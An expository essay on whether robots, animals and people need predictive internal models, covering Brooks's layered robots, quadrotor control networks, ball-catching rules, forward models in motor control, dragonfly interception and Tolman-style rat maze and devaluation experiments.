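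The physical layout of Braitenberg's vehicle lets it find a lamp without calculating the lamp's position or planning a path. The sensor on the lamp's side gets more light, and each turn changes the readings that control the next turn. The vehicle needs no stored state, but having none means it can't find the lamp once somebody switches the lamp off.

Virgo and colleagues mention Braitenberg's work among the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem, but under their own theorem an observer can attribute a model to machines like his.

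### Layers that override one another

Most early mobile robots planned their actions using an internal model of the world. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* describes Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970. A computer added information from Shakey's camera to a symbolic model of its surroundings, and a planning program used the model to work out a series of actions. This worked only in bare, carefully lit rooms containing large painted blocks. Later robots of this kind often took between one and five minutes to complete each cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting, which is too slow for a room with people walking about.

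At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Brooks's group replaced this sequence with layers that all run at once. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour. In the group's first robot, Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, stronger at close range, and added the pushes to get a direction. A second layer made the robot wander, choosing a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it toward distant places.

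Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, explains how one layer overrides another. The layers consist of small *state machines*, which have a few registers and timers and send short messages along wires. A new machine can *inhibit* an existing wire, which blocks its messages, or *suppress* it, which replaces them with messages from the new machine. Each intervention lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so a layer that stops sending messages soon loses control. In the robot Allen, the wandering layer added its chosen direction to the pushes from obstacles and used the total to suppress the simpler avoidance command. A separate reflex still stopped the robot if something was right in front of it.

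Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram, walks using this method. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes its controller as a network of 57 state machines, none of which plans a step. Whenever a leg is up, one machine swings it forward and another puts it down. A further machine adds up the forward and backward angles of all six legs and adjusts the legs to bring the total towards zero, so when some legs swing forward, the legs on the ground push backward and the robot advances. Another machine lifts the legs in order, for example three at a time every 1.2 seconds.

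The first 32 machines were enough for Genghis to walk, but it tilted a lot on rough ground. Brooks tested it on a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. He added machines that eased a leg upwards when the force on it was too high, which reduced the variation in forward and backward tilt by 35 per cent. Later additions brought the reduction to 47 per cent. The final machine made Genghis follow people. When the heat sensors detected someone to one side, this machine shortened the backward push of the legs on that side, which turned the robot towards the person.

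Genghis has some stored state. If a leg meets resistance as it swings forward, the robot stores a greater height for that leg's next step. This number only controls how high the leg goes. The apparent foresight was the designer's, as it was with the thermostat.

Brooks describes Genghis's network in enough detail to show that nothing in it predicts the result of a step. A robot can therefore walk over moderately rough ground and follow a slow-walking person without a predictive model. The tests don't show whether a robot with such a model would walk better, because Brooks compared Genghis only with simpler versions of itself.

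### The world as its own model

Another of the MIT robots, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its can finder lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started the arm moving when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would pull back with it as if the robot had found it. Brooks saw this flexibility as an advantage of having no internal expectations about what would happen next.

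Herbert is one of Brooks's main examples of the principle that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs only to sense the right things often enough. This is a good argument against storing facts that the robot can easily check. But the world cannot replace a predictive model, because it does not provide what Moerland and colleagues called reversible access, the ability to try an action and then return to the earlier state. A robot can safely push a door to find out whether it is locked, but it could be damaged if it drove into a stairwell to find out how deep it is.

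In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks describes a robot's parts as parallel "activity producers" that deal directly with the world and relatively little with one another. Richens and colleagues cite this paper for the view that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in model-free agents. However, Brooks is more moderate in *New Approaches to Robotics*, where he denies that robots need *complete* internal models of their surroundings and says the new robots had successfully used representations, expectations and plans.

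One of these robots, Toto, built a map. When it recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or corridor, one of a set of identical units came to represent that place and formed links to the units for neighbouring places. After someone chose a destination by pressing a button, activity spread along the links from the destination's unit and guided the robot there. This is close to planning with a map, since the links correspond to connections in the building and the robot uses them to find its way. Toto shows that a map needn't be a central list of symbols, but not that a robot can make the same journeys without a map.

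Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a video game using a network of logic gates. Brooks presents it as part of the same movement, but it too had operations for predicting the consequences of actions such as launching a projectile.

### A leg with and without its sensor

Brooks's group designed its networks by hand. In 1992, Randall Beer and John Gallagher used simulated evolution to find neural networks that made a simulated six-legged insect walk. Their program repeatedly selected the more successful networks and produced altered copies of them. Each leg had a small network and could have a sensor that measured the leg's angle.

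When the sensor was always available, evolution produced networks that depended on it. A leg pushed backward until it reached a certain angle, and the sensor's signal then caused it to lift and swing forward. The leg's position set the timing, so the network didn't have to, and the rhythm stopped without the sensor. Networks that evolved with no sensor generated their own rhythm. So did networks that evolved with the sensor available only some of the time, but the sensor's signal could adjust their rhythm.

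In these last networks, stored state makes up for a missing signal. The rhythm only continues a familiar pattern, and it can't be used to predict how the leg would respond to a different command. An engineer might still call it a model of the leg's movement, in the same sense that an oscillator in a cruise control is a model of regular hills and lets the controller cope with them perfectly.

### Beyond insects

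In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) questions how far Brooks's approach can go beyond tasks that an insect could do. Kirsh agrees that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no reasoning, and gives jigsaw puzzles as an example. A player can see or test whether a piece fits, and doesn't need to look ahead because a correct piece never spoils a later move. Kirsh argues that the present situation can determine what to do only if it offers enough perceptible cues and the actions they suggest have no irreversibly bad consequences.

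Making tea for guests does not fully meet these conditions. The host has to provide enough cups and arrange them so they stay on the tray all the way to the parlour. Kirsh gives many other examples, including anticipating how other people will behave, taking precautions against dangers out of sight, following advice and working out how much paper is needed to wrap a parcel.

Not all of these examples require a predictive model. Kirsh argues mainly for concepts, which let a creature recognise what different things have in common, and says that many ways of thinking with concepts do not involve a detailed model of the world. Someone can follow the advice "turn left at the church" with a concept of a church and a little memory. The tea tray is a better case for prediction, since the first sign of a bad arrangement may be a broken cup. Even here, Kirsh allows that a creature might be "pre-tuned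 to the future". An experienced waiter, for instance, might have a reliable rule for loading trays.

An agent would need too many such rules. Kirsh considers a table listing how a robot should grip each shape of object. The right grip also depends on weight, hardness and smoothness, so the table would become enormous. Kirsh thinks people more likely work out a grip when they need it. This is a good argument against a huge table, but the robot could also work out its grip from the object's present properties without predicting what each possible grip would do.

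The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a related objection in 1994. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, explains that they accepted robot insects and governors as examples of behaviour without representations, but argued that the surroundings in these examples always supplied a suitable signal. They called a problem *representation-hungry* if it concerned something absent or abstract. Absent things include tomorrow morning's coffee and a merely possible event that someone is imagining. Abstract things, in their sense, are present but have no distinctive signal in common. The pope's belongings are an example, because a ring and a robe look nothing alike and neither has a visible feature marking it as his.

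Clark and Toribio give the example of macaques, which groom high-ranking females and tend to get their support in fights. Other macaques avoid fights with those they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming, so they presumably retain some trace of what they saw. But a macaque could remember to avoid a particular rival without predicting what the female would do. This would be a state representation, like the robot's note of its room in the dark. Possible events make a stronger case for a predictive model, because an agent can neither see nor remember the result of something it has never tried.

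Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained how to solve these problems without representations, not that representations were strictly necessary. Facchin, who rejects representations altogether, replies that the necessary information is generally available in the environment. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, argue that absent and abstract things cannot settle the dispute, because whether thinking about them requires representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. That may be right about the general theory of the mind, but robot builders still face a practical difficulty. A vehicle that has to reach a lamp after somebody has switched it off needs either another cue or some record of where the lamp was.

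### One network for ten quadrotors

Engineers now often train a neural network to control a walking or flying robot. The network turns a history of sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers usually train the network in a simulator, which the robot doesn't need when it operates.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a single network to fly many kinds of quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. This is difficult because different quadrotors need different commands. For example, a quadrotor whose motors can lift twice its weight hovers at half its maximum thrust, while one whose motors can lift four times its weight hovers at a quarter. The team first trained 1,000 networks, each to fly a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one network to imitate them all without giving it the properties of the quadrotor it was flying. Its inputs are the quadrotor's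 position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, along with the network's last command. It also has a memory of 16 numbers, which it updates at every step.

The finished network has only 2,084 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Without further training, it flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On a figure-of-eight course that took 5.5 seconds per lap, its error averaged 20 centimetres. On the Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a network trained specifically for that quadrotor in other work. The new network also recovered after somebody hit a quadrotor from below and tipped it by more than 90 degrees.

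To find out what the memory contained, Eschmann and colleagues tried to read the quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio from it, although the network had not been trained to estimate this ratio. They used a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the 16 numbers. In simulated flights not used to train the probe, it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Its typical error was about 0.22, compared with about 0.96 for always guessing the average. The estimate also improved during a flight.

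The memory therefore encodes information about a hidden property of the quadrotor, its thrust-to-weight ratio, but this does not prove that the network estimates the ratio and uses the estimate to choose a command. The memory might instead store the thrust that has been keeping the quadrotor at the right height, which would also reveal the ratio. Similarly, the value of the cruise control's integrator on a given hill depended on the engine's response, although the integrator was only adjusting the throttle.

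Several quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down in real flights, which gives a clue to how the network adapts. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this fault in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think that the network uses changes in velocity to estimate the effects of its recent commands. If so, the network learns about the quadrotor from the past, without needing to compare possible future commands.

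Eschmann and colleagues describe earlier projects on walking robots in which one network could observe details of the terrain in a simulator, and a second network learned to imitate it using only sensors in the robot's own body. If the first network takes shorter steps on slippery ground, the second can do the same only when its recent readings or its memory differ between slippery and firm ground. As in Nayebi's theorem about memory, good performance then requires some information about friction. But the network need not store a value for friction or be able to predict a slip.

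The quadrotor network also has limits. It was trained on thrust-to-weight ratios no higher than 5, and in a different simulator it could still control a quadrotor with a ratio of about 12, but with a substantial error in height. Some of the small real quadrotors badly overshot the figure-of-eight when the team pushed them to fly faster. Eschmann and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the network received no information about the course ahead. With that information, it could prepare for a turn, even if it still could not simulate the quadrotor's response.

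These flights show that a small fixed policy with memory can control unfamiliar quadrotors without running a simulator or searching through alternative commands. They are less conclusive than Genghis as evidence that the task needs no predictive model, because training set the network's parameters and nobody can read their purpose from a wiring diagram. An investigator could test whether the network uses the 16 numbers in its memory by replacing them in mid-flight with those from a heavier quadrotor and checking whether the thrust rises. Even if it did, showing that the network could predict the results of commands it had not given would require separate evidence.

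## Catching and chasing moving targets

Nobody has a wiring diagram for a baseball player or a dragonfly, as Brooks had for his walking robot, so researchers have to infer from behaviour whether a person or animal uses a predictive model. Catching is a good task for this because prediction and some simple tracking rules can both get the catcher to the right place in time, but in certain conditions they lead to different movements.

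*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes a predictive account proposed by Saxberg. In this account, a baseball outfielder sees the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, then runs to the predicted landing point and waits. In 1968, Seville Chapman proposed a rule that does not require the fielder to know the landing point.

### Chapman's rule

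Suppose a batter hits a ball straight towards a fielder with horizontal speed u and upward speed v, and there is no air drag. At time t, the ball's height above eye level is vt − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. (For simplicity, the ball also starts at eye level.) It returns to eye level at time T = 2v/g, so its height can also be written as gt(T − t)/2. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t). Seen from there, the tangent of its elevation angle γ is the height divided by this distance:

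tan γ = [gt(T − t)/2] / [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u).

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, even while the ball is falling. From other places along the ball's path, the rate changes. For example, if u and v are both 20 metres per second and g is rounded to 10, the ball stays up for 4 seconds and lands 80 metres from the bat. Three fielders who stood still would see these tangents:

| Time | 70 m from the bat | 80 m from the bat | 90 m from the bat |
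|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The tangent rises faster and faster for the fielder who is too close to the bat, and more and more slowly for the one who is too far away. Chapman's rule is to run back in the first case and forward in the second, to keep the rate constant. If a fielder keeps the tangent equal to kt, for some constant k, the horizontal distance to the ball is g(T − t)/(2k), which reaches zero at time T, when the ball arrives. The fielder who starts at 90 metres can keep the rate constant by running forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second.

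Researchers call this *optical acceleration cancellation*. It is feedback control, and the fielder doesn't need to know g, u, v or the landing point. The ball's apparent acceleration indicates whether it will land in front of the fielder or behind, which is information about the future, but the fielder only has to react to it.

Chapman wrongly believed that air drag and spin had little effect on a baseball, as McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) point out in *Paradoxical pop-ups*. Chapman's rule still works for realistic outfield balls because the fielder keeps correcting, but it works less well for very high balls over the infield, which have strong backspin. The spin slows their horizontal motion on the way up and speeds it up on the way down, and some fly in a loop. In simulations, a fielder who follows the rule runs back and forth under these balls, much as professional players do.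 This similarity supports the rule, but a fielder whose internal simulation assumed an ordinary parabola would also misjudge these balls.

### Tests in virtual reality

People seem to be poor at judging acceleration, which is a problem for Chapman's rule. *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* (McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser, 1995) proposed that fielders instead run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. With this strategy, called the *linear optical trajectory*, fielders judge direction instead of timing. It is also a tracking rule, since the fielder does not predict where the ball will land.

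All three accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths for ordinary balls. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), Fink, Foo and Warren therefore changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Brown University (2010) reports that eight varsity baseball and four varsity softball players took part. They wore headsets and ran freely in a room 40 feet (12 metres) square while the researchers recorded the positions of their heads and gloves.

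Changing the example above shows how this can distinguish between the accounts. Suppose the ball reaches its highest point after 2 seconds and then falls at a constant 10 metres per second. It still lands at 80 metres after 4 seconds. A fielder who predicted the landing point from the first half of the flight would stand there and catch it. A fielder following Chapman's rule would see the tangent reach 0.5 and stop rising, and would therefore run forward, away from the right place.

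The players' movements matched Chapman's rule and not the other two accounts. This is good evidence against fielders predicting the landing point once and then running there, but weaker evidence against their continually updating the prediction. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) propose a model that keeps updating, and say that its predictions are almost indistinguishable from those of the tracking rule unless gravity changes. The predictions may be easier to tell apart for the balls in the 2009 experiment, because changing a ball's vertical motion is much like changing gravity.

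Aguado and López-Moliner analysed how eleven people tried to intercept virtual footballs launched from 40 metres away. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. When gravity was stronger, people tended to move away from the ball, whereas the tracking rule predicted movement towards it. People who partly expected normal gravity would make this mistake because they would overestimate the ball's time in the air. The predictive model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in sideways speed, compared with 94 per cent for the tracking rule. The predictive model had an extra parameter, but the tracking rule failed to reproduce the pattern even when the researchers gave it more freedom.

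However, the task did encourage prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and the participants had to go to where they thought it would land and press a button when they thought it had returned to eye level. The model also requires little simulation. At launch, it calculates the flight time as 2sγ̇/(gθ), where s is the ball's diameter, θ is its apparent size and γ̇ is the rate at which its elevation angle increases. This forecasts what the ball will do, as Kelvin forecast the tide. The researchers lean towards an interpretation in which the brain need not contain an explicit representation of gravity.

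### When the ball is out of sight

A hidden ball is an everyday example of Clark and Toribio's absent targets. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) discusses the argument that real fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land and run there without watching it. The famous example is Willie Mays, who turned his back on a ball in the 1954 World Series, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder.

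This is less conclusive than it seems. In the example without air drag, a fielder who follows Chapman's rule runs at a constant speed. If he stops looking at the ball and keeps running at that speed, he will still arrive in time. A little stored state is enough to get him there, though he also has to know when to raise his glove.

The button presses in the gravity experiment are better evidence that people use prior knowledge when they cannot see the ball. The presses were only about 50 milliseconds late on average, but later when gravity was stronger and earlier when the ball was larger than a normal football. Someone who expected a normal football would make both errors, because a larger ball looks closer than it is. The tracking rules do not predict any effect of size.

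### The problem of delay

Prediction can also be useful while the target is visible. People begin to correct a hand movement roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds after a target jumps (Márquez, Lemus and Treviño, 2026, *Preventing late corrections reveals anticipatory motor control*). A ball moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second, so a hand aimed at the ball's last seen position would be aimed metres behind it.

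Delay also makes it difficult to control one's own body. Suppose a controller has to move a hand 10 centimetres. Every tenth of a second, it moves the hand by the whole distance that seems to remain, but its information about the hand's position is a tenth of a second old. It moves the hand to 10 centimetres, still registers it at zero, and moves it on to 20. The hand then goes back to zero and repeats the cycle forever. If the controller corrects only a quarter of the apparent distance each time, the hand settles down, but it takes six moves to get within a centimetre of the target. Feedback can therefore cope with delay by making smaller corrections, which slows the movement.

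The Smith predictor avoids much of this problem by sending a copy of each command to a simulation of the hand. After the first move, the simulated hand is at 10 centimetres, so the controller stops. The predictor also stores the simulated position for a tenth of a second, then compares it with the delayed view of the real hand. If the two match, the controller does nothing. If someone has pushed the hand 2 centimetres away, the difference appears a tenth of a second later and the controller corrects it.

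*A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters* describes how Miall and colleagues used this design to model human movement. They suggested that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, contains a *forward model*, a transition function for the body that predicts its next state from its present state and a motor command. An *inverse model* computes the command that would produce a desired change.

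### Finding a hand in the dark

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, tested whether people use a forward model to keep track of their hands. Eight people each performed 300 trials. In each trial, they saw their arm for two seconds, then moved a hand along a line in the dark until they heard a tone. They then used a trackball to mark where they thought the hand was. In some trials, a motor gently pushed the hand forward or held it back.

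People overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres for movements lasting about one second, then gradually shrank for longer movements. Wolpert and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a calculation that predicts the hand's position from the motor command, then corrects the prediction using sensation from the arm. They assumed that the brain overestimates the effect of forces on the arm, so the prediction overshoots until sensation corrects it. Neither motor commands nor sensation alone could produce the rise and fall in error.

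This is strong evidence for prediction, but only of the hand's current position. The robot with slipping wheels and a dim camera also predicted its own position, but it looked up its next move in a table.

Treviño, Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception*, found a similar difference between knowing one's own position and knowing the target's. Twenty people used a joystick to chase a dot that changed direction every half second. Their movements lined up less well with the dot's future positions when it was hidden, but hiding their own cursor had little effect. The participants may have tracked the cursor with a forward model, but they could also feel the joystick's angle.

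Evidence from patients supports the proposed role of the cerebellum. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control* reports that a control loop without a Smith predictor best described the reaching movements of people with cerebellar damage, whereas a loop with one best described those of healthy people of the same age.

Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, offers a rival explanation of how people cope with delay. Models of reaching usually guide the hand by its distance from the target. Bingham's models use information about time instead, and remain stable under delay without an internal forward model. Stable reaching therefore does not prove that the brain contains a forward model. But Bingham's explanation does not obviously account for the errors that people made in the dark, when they could not see their hand.

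The compensation for delay might also be less specific than a model of the body. In *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control*, a simulated cerebellum learned to help the eyes follow a moving scene. The result was a general correction for lag that did not resemble the mechanics of the eye. According to the paper, however, the simulation was too simple for definite conclusions.

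Some movements end before any sensory feedback about them arrives. *Sensorimotor control* gives the example of the eye's rapid jumps. Even these do not necessarily require a simulation, since the brain could store a command for each size of jump.

Robot experiments allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can switch prediction on and off. In *A General Purpose Method for Robotic Interception of Non-Cooperative Dynamic Targets* (2025), robots with poor sensing intercepted the target in 1 of 15 trials without motion prediction and in 14 of 15 with it. Prediction made no difference when sensing was good.

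### The dragonfly's head

A dragonfly takes about half a second to catch an insect in the air. Researchers used to think that it only had to keep the prey at a constant angle as it approached. Two ships will collide if their bearings from each other stay the same while the distance shrinks, so a dragonfly could intercept its prey this way without calculating where they would meet. Guided missiles keep the angle constant with a rule called *proportional navigation*, turning at a rate proportional to how fast the target's direction changes.

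Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin, Anthony Leonardo and their colleagues tested this idea in a study published online in December 2014 and in print in 2015. According to HHMI, the medical institute where they worked, they put reflective markers on dragonflies and filmed them with a high-speed camera so they could measure the direction of the head and body separately. The prey was either a fruit fly or a bead whose movements the team could control with a pulley.

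The dragonflies always approached from below, and they turned their bodies to line up with the prey's path even when the prey was flying straight. These turns would have swept the prey's image across the eye, but the head turned the opposite way and kept the image centred. It did so within about 4 milliseconds of the body's movement, whereas the dragonflies took about 50 milliseconds to react when the prey changed course. The head movements were therefore too fast to be visual reactions. The team concluded that dragonflies use forward and inverse models of their own bodies, along with models of the prey's motion.

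A simpler rule could also produce these head movements. Suppose the command that turns the body 20 degrees to the left also goes to the neck, where it turns the head 20 degrees to the right. The head would then compensate without waiting for visual feedback. This connection would encode a fact about how the body responds to commands, much as the gain in a linear quadratic regulator reflects the designer's calculations, but the dragonfly couldn't use it to compare possible turns. The head could also follow steadily moving prey by continuing to turn at its present speed. Leonardo says that guessing where prey will be a moment later does not take a very complicated model. The study rules out control by visual feedback alone, but doesn't show how general the dragonfly's predictions are.

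Attaching a small weight to a dragonfly's wing could help test whether it uses one model of its body to control both its head and its steering. Suppose the weight made the usual command turn the body 15 degrees instead of 20. The head would probably turn too far at first. If the dragonfly used one model for both, practice that corrected the head movements should also improve the steering. If it used separate connections, it might have to adjust each one separately.

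Other research suggests that much of the hunt depends on simple rules. Lin and Leonardo (2017) found in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* that dragonflies select prey according to its motion and its position relative to their gaze and body, so that they take off when conditions favour a catch. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that several guidance rules fit the resulting flight paths equally well. In *Dragonfly-Inspired Algorithms for Intercept Trajectory Planning*, Chance simulated a dragonfly that kept the prey's image at a chosen point on its eye and moved that point to allow for its own turns.

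Some predatory flies may need even less. *Interception by two predatory fly species* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) explained the flights of a robber fly and a killer fly with a feedback rule called proportional navigation. *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2022) explained the robber fly's detours around an obstacle by adding a second feedback rule, which turns the fly away from anything that expands in its view. Fish, by contrast, seem to rely on prediction. In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, the chase was best explained by separate forecasts of the prey's movement and the fish's own movement.

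### Aiming ahead

The shape of a path is often a poor guide to how an animal or person chose it. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target*, calculated the best paths for an agent that plans its whole course at the start. If only effort and the final distance from the target matter, the agent should head straight for a point at or near the target's future position. If staying close during the chase also matters a great deal, the agent should follow the target around. An observer might mistake this second path for a series of reactions, although the agent planned it in advance.

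Aiming ahead does not require a simulator either. The agents in this study learned by a model-free method, and their actions depended on a weighted sum of facts about the target. For example, an agent can catch a steadily moving target along a line in two seconds by travelling at the target's speed plus half the initial distance between them per second. This rule accounts for where the target will be, but it works only for two-second chases.

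In the experiment by Márquez and colleagues, people aimed ahead. Sixty students used a mouse to move a cursor along the bottom of a screen and catch a falling dot. In some blocks of trials, the cursor froze for the last part of the fall while the dot remained visible. The longest freeze lasted 833 milliseconds, in which time a dot drifting sideways at 3 degrees of visual angle per second would move another 2.5 degrees. A cursor 2 degrees wide that was directly below the dot when the freeze began would miss it.

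The students caught 87 per cent of the dots with no freeze, 96 per cent with the shortest freeze and still 78 per cent with the longest. When a freeze was coming, their hands moved towards the landing point earlier. They could not have caught so many by following the dot's current position, but they might have learned from hundreds of trials how far ahead to aim for each kind of fall. The earlier movement appeared in the first trials of each frozen block, which suggests something more flexible than slow practice at each freeze length. It might also have been a general decision to get into position early.

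A stronger test would train people on some speeds and freeze lengths, then tell them the length of a new freeze and measure their first attempt. Someone with a predictive model could work out the new lead immediately, while someone who had learned a separate lead for each case would need more practice. However, someone using a simple formula linking speed and time would also pass. That formula would fail if the dot accelerated differently. The test could then measure whether a few examples of the new motion were enough for people to correct their aim at speeds they had not yet tried.

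*Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* reports that people chasing an opponent sometimes changed direction before they could have seen the opponent turn, and sometimes when the opponent did not turn at all. A rule that responds only to the opponent's current movement cannot explain these changes of direction. A habit of guessing could explain them, unless the early turns depended on what that particular opponent was likely to do.

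Fielders also have to decide whether a ball is worth chasing. Chapman's rule gets a fielder to the ball only if the fielder can run fast enough, and it gives no way to judge this in advance. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, added limits on the fielder's speed and acceleration to the rule, but found that it still did not explain people's judgements of which balls they could catch. Those judgements might come from a prediction, or from a visual cue that experienced players have learned to associate with balls they cannot reach.

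## Experiments that change the reward or the route

A skilled catcher may be predicting where the ball will go or following a well-practised rule, and both often lead to the same catch. Psychologists can also separate prediction from practice by letting an animal or a person learn a task, changing one fact about it, and watching the next choice before trial and error can teach a new habit. In the ring of four rooms, the robot with a map passes this test when its goal changes, and the robot with a table for one goal fails.

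An experiment can change the reward, such as whether there is food at the end of a maze, or the route, such as which door is open. Some agents can adjust immediately to a new reward but not to a new route, so the two changes provide different evidence.

### Food on the eleventh day

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning strengthened connections between stimuli and responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they liked to compare this to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats in a maze learned a "cognitive map" of it instead.

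*Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. Three groups of rats ran through a difficult maze each day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Rats in the third group could not know about the food until they reached it, so the next day's run was the test. Graphs in the University of Central Florida's *Psych in Real Life* show that this group's error score fell from about 16 on day 11 to about 5 on day 12, matching the rats that had always found food. The rats that never found food stayed at about 16.

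A model-free learner of the kind described earlier would struggle to improve this quickly. It adjusts the value of each turn using the value of the next place, so the first meal would change only the value of the last turn. Because the maze had 14 junctions, the food would not affect the first turn until the fourteenth meal. A learner that remembered its whole path could spread the credit faster, but it would also give some credit to its wrong turns. The rats had apparently learned something about the maze before it contained any food, which Tolman called *latent learning*.

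Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often overstated this result. Some claimed that it proved rats can learn without any reward, or that only a cognitive map could explain it. But the unfed rats' error scores had already fallen from about 30 to 16, so something other than food may have been rewarding them, such as getting out of the maze. That would explain their gradual improvement better than the sudden one on day 12. The rats that always found food took about six days to go from 16 errors to 5, while the rats that first found it on day 11 took one day.

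### Food that has lost its value

Tolman and Honzik added a reward, whereas Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in 1981 that made an existing reward worse. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

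The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed the lever less. They could not have learned this from the results of pressing, because pressing had never made them ill and now produced no pellets. They must have connected the lever with the pellets, and the pellets with their new, lower value. A learner that stored only a value for pressing would have kept pressing as before. The link from lever to pellets is a very small predictive model, equivalent to one entry in the map of the ring.

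A rat that fails to adjust when its reward changes may have a model but not yet have learned about the change. In several experiments, rats that had worked for sugar were made ill once, and they later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Balleine and colleagues think that the illness made the sugar disgusting, but that the rats had to taste it to find out. They trained 16 rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, to get a sugar solution. Some rats received an injection that made them ill straight after training, and others received it six hours later. The next day, the rats injected straight after training performed the second action less than the others, but did not perform the first action less. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second. So an action immediately before food may depend on a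 simpler reaction to the food.

Practice can also remove the effect. In 1982, Adams reported that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500. Psychologists call behaviour that persists after its reward is devalued a *habit*. Before the food was devalued, an observer could not have told the two kinds of pressing apart. The rats with more training may still have known what the lever produced, so the result shows only that they no longer used any such knowledge to decide whether to press.

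Later work suggests that repetition does not always create a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in the 1980s that extensively trained rats could still respond to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had been trained for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they were allowed to drink some beforehand, although individual rats varied. Results in people are also mixed. A 2009 study reported habits in people who had spent three days pressing keys for sweets and corn chips, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments that failed to create habits, including attempts to repeat the 2009 study.

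### Detours and shortcuts

Tolman and Honzik also tested a change of route. Three paths of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones joined before they reached it. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces the experiment with simulated rats. The simulated rats made 12 runs on the first day with all paths open, then 156 runs over the next 13 days with the shortest path blocked before the junction. On day 15, the block was on the stretch that the two shorter paths shared.

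A rat in the habit of turning from the shortest path to the middle one would try the middle path and run into the new block. A rat that knew where the paths joined could go straight to the longest path, and Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats usually did. Similarly, the map robot changed its route from C after it found the locked door from D.

A more famous test, the sunburst maze, has held up badly. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path. They then blocked this path and added 18 straight ones, spread out like the rays of the sun. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path leading towards the food, and no more than nine took any other single path. But the only light in the room was behind the food, so the rats could have been heading for the light rather than using a map.

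*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies. Animals or people favoured the shortcut in only 17 per cent of the experiments, paths next to the blocked one in 32 per cent, and no particular path in 26 per cent. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes a close replication from 1947 in which no rat took the shortcut, even after extra training.

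The light may matter to people too. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze. According to Kim, 4 of 20 people took the shortcut when there was a light at the goal, but only 1 of 20 did when the lighting gave no clue to the goal's position. Seven people in the second group took a path next to the blocked one.

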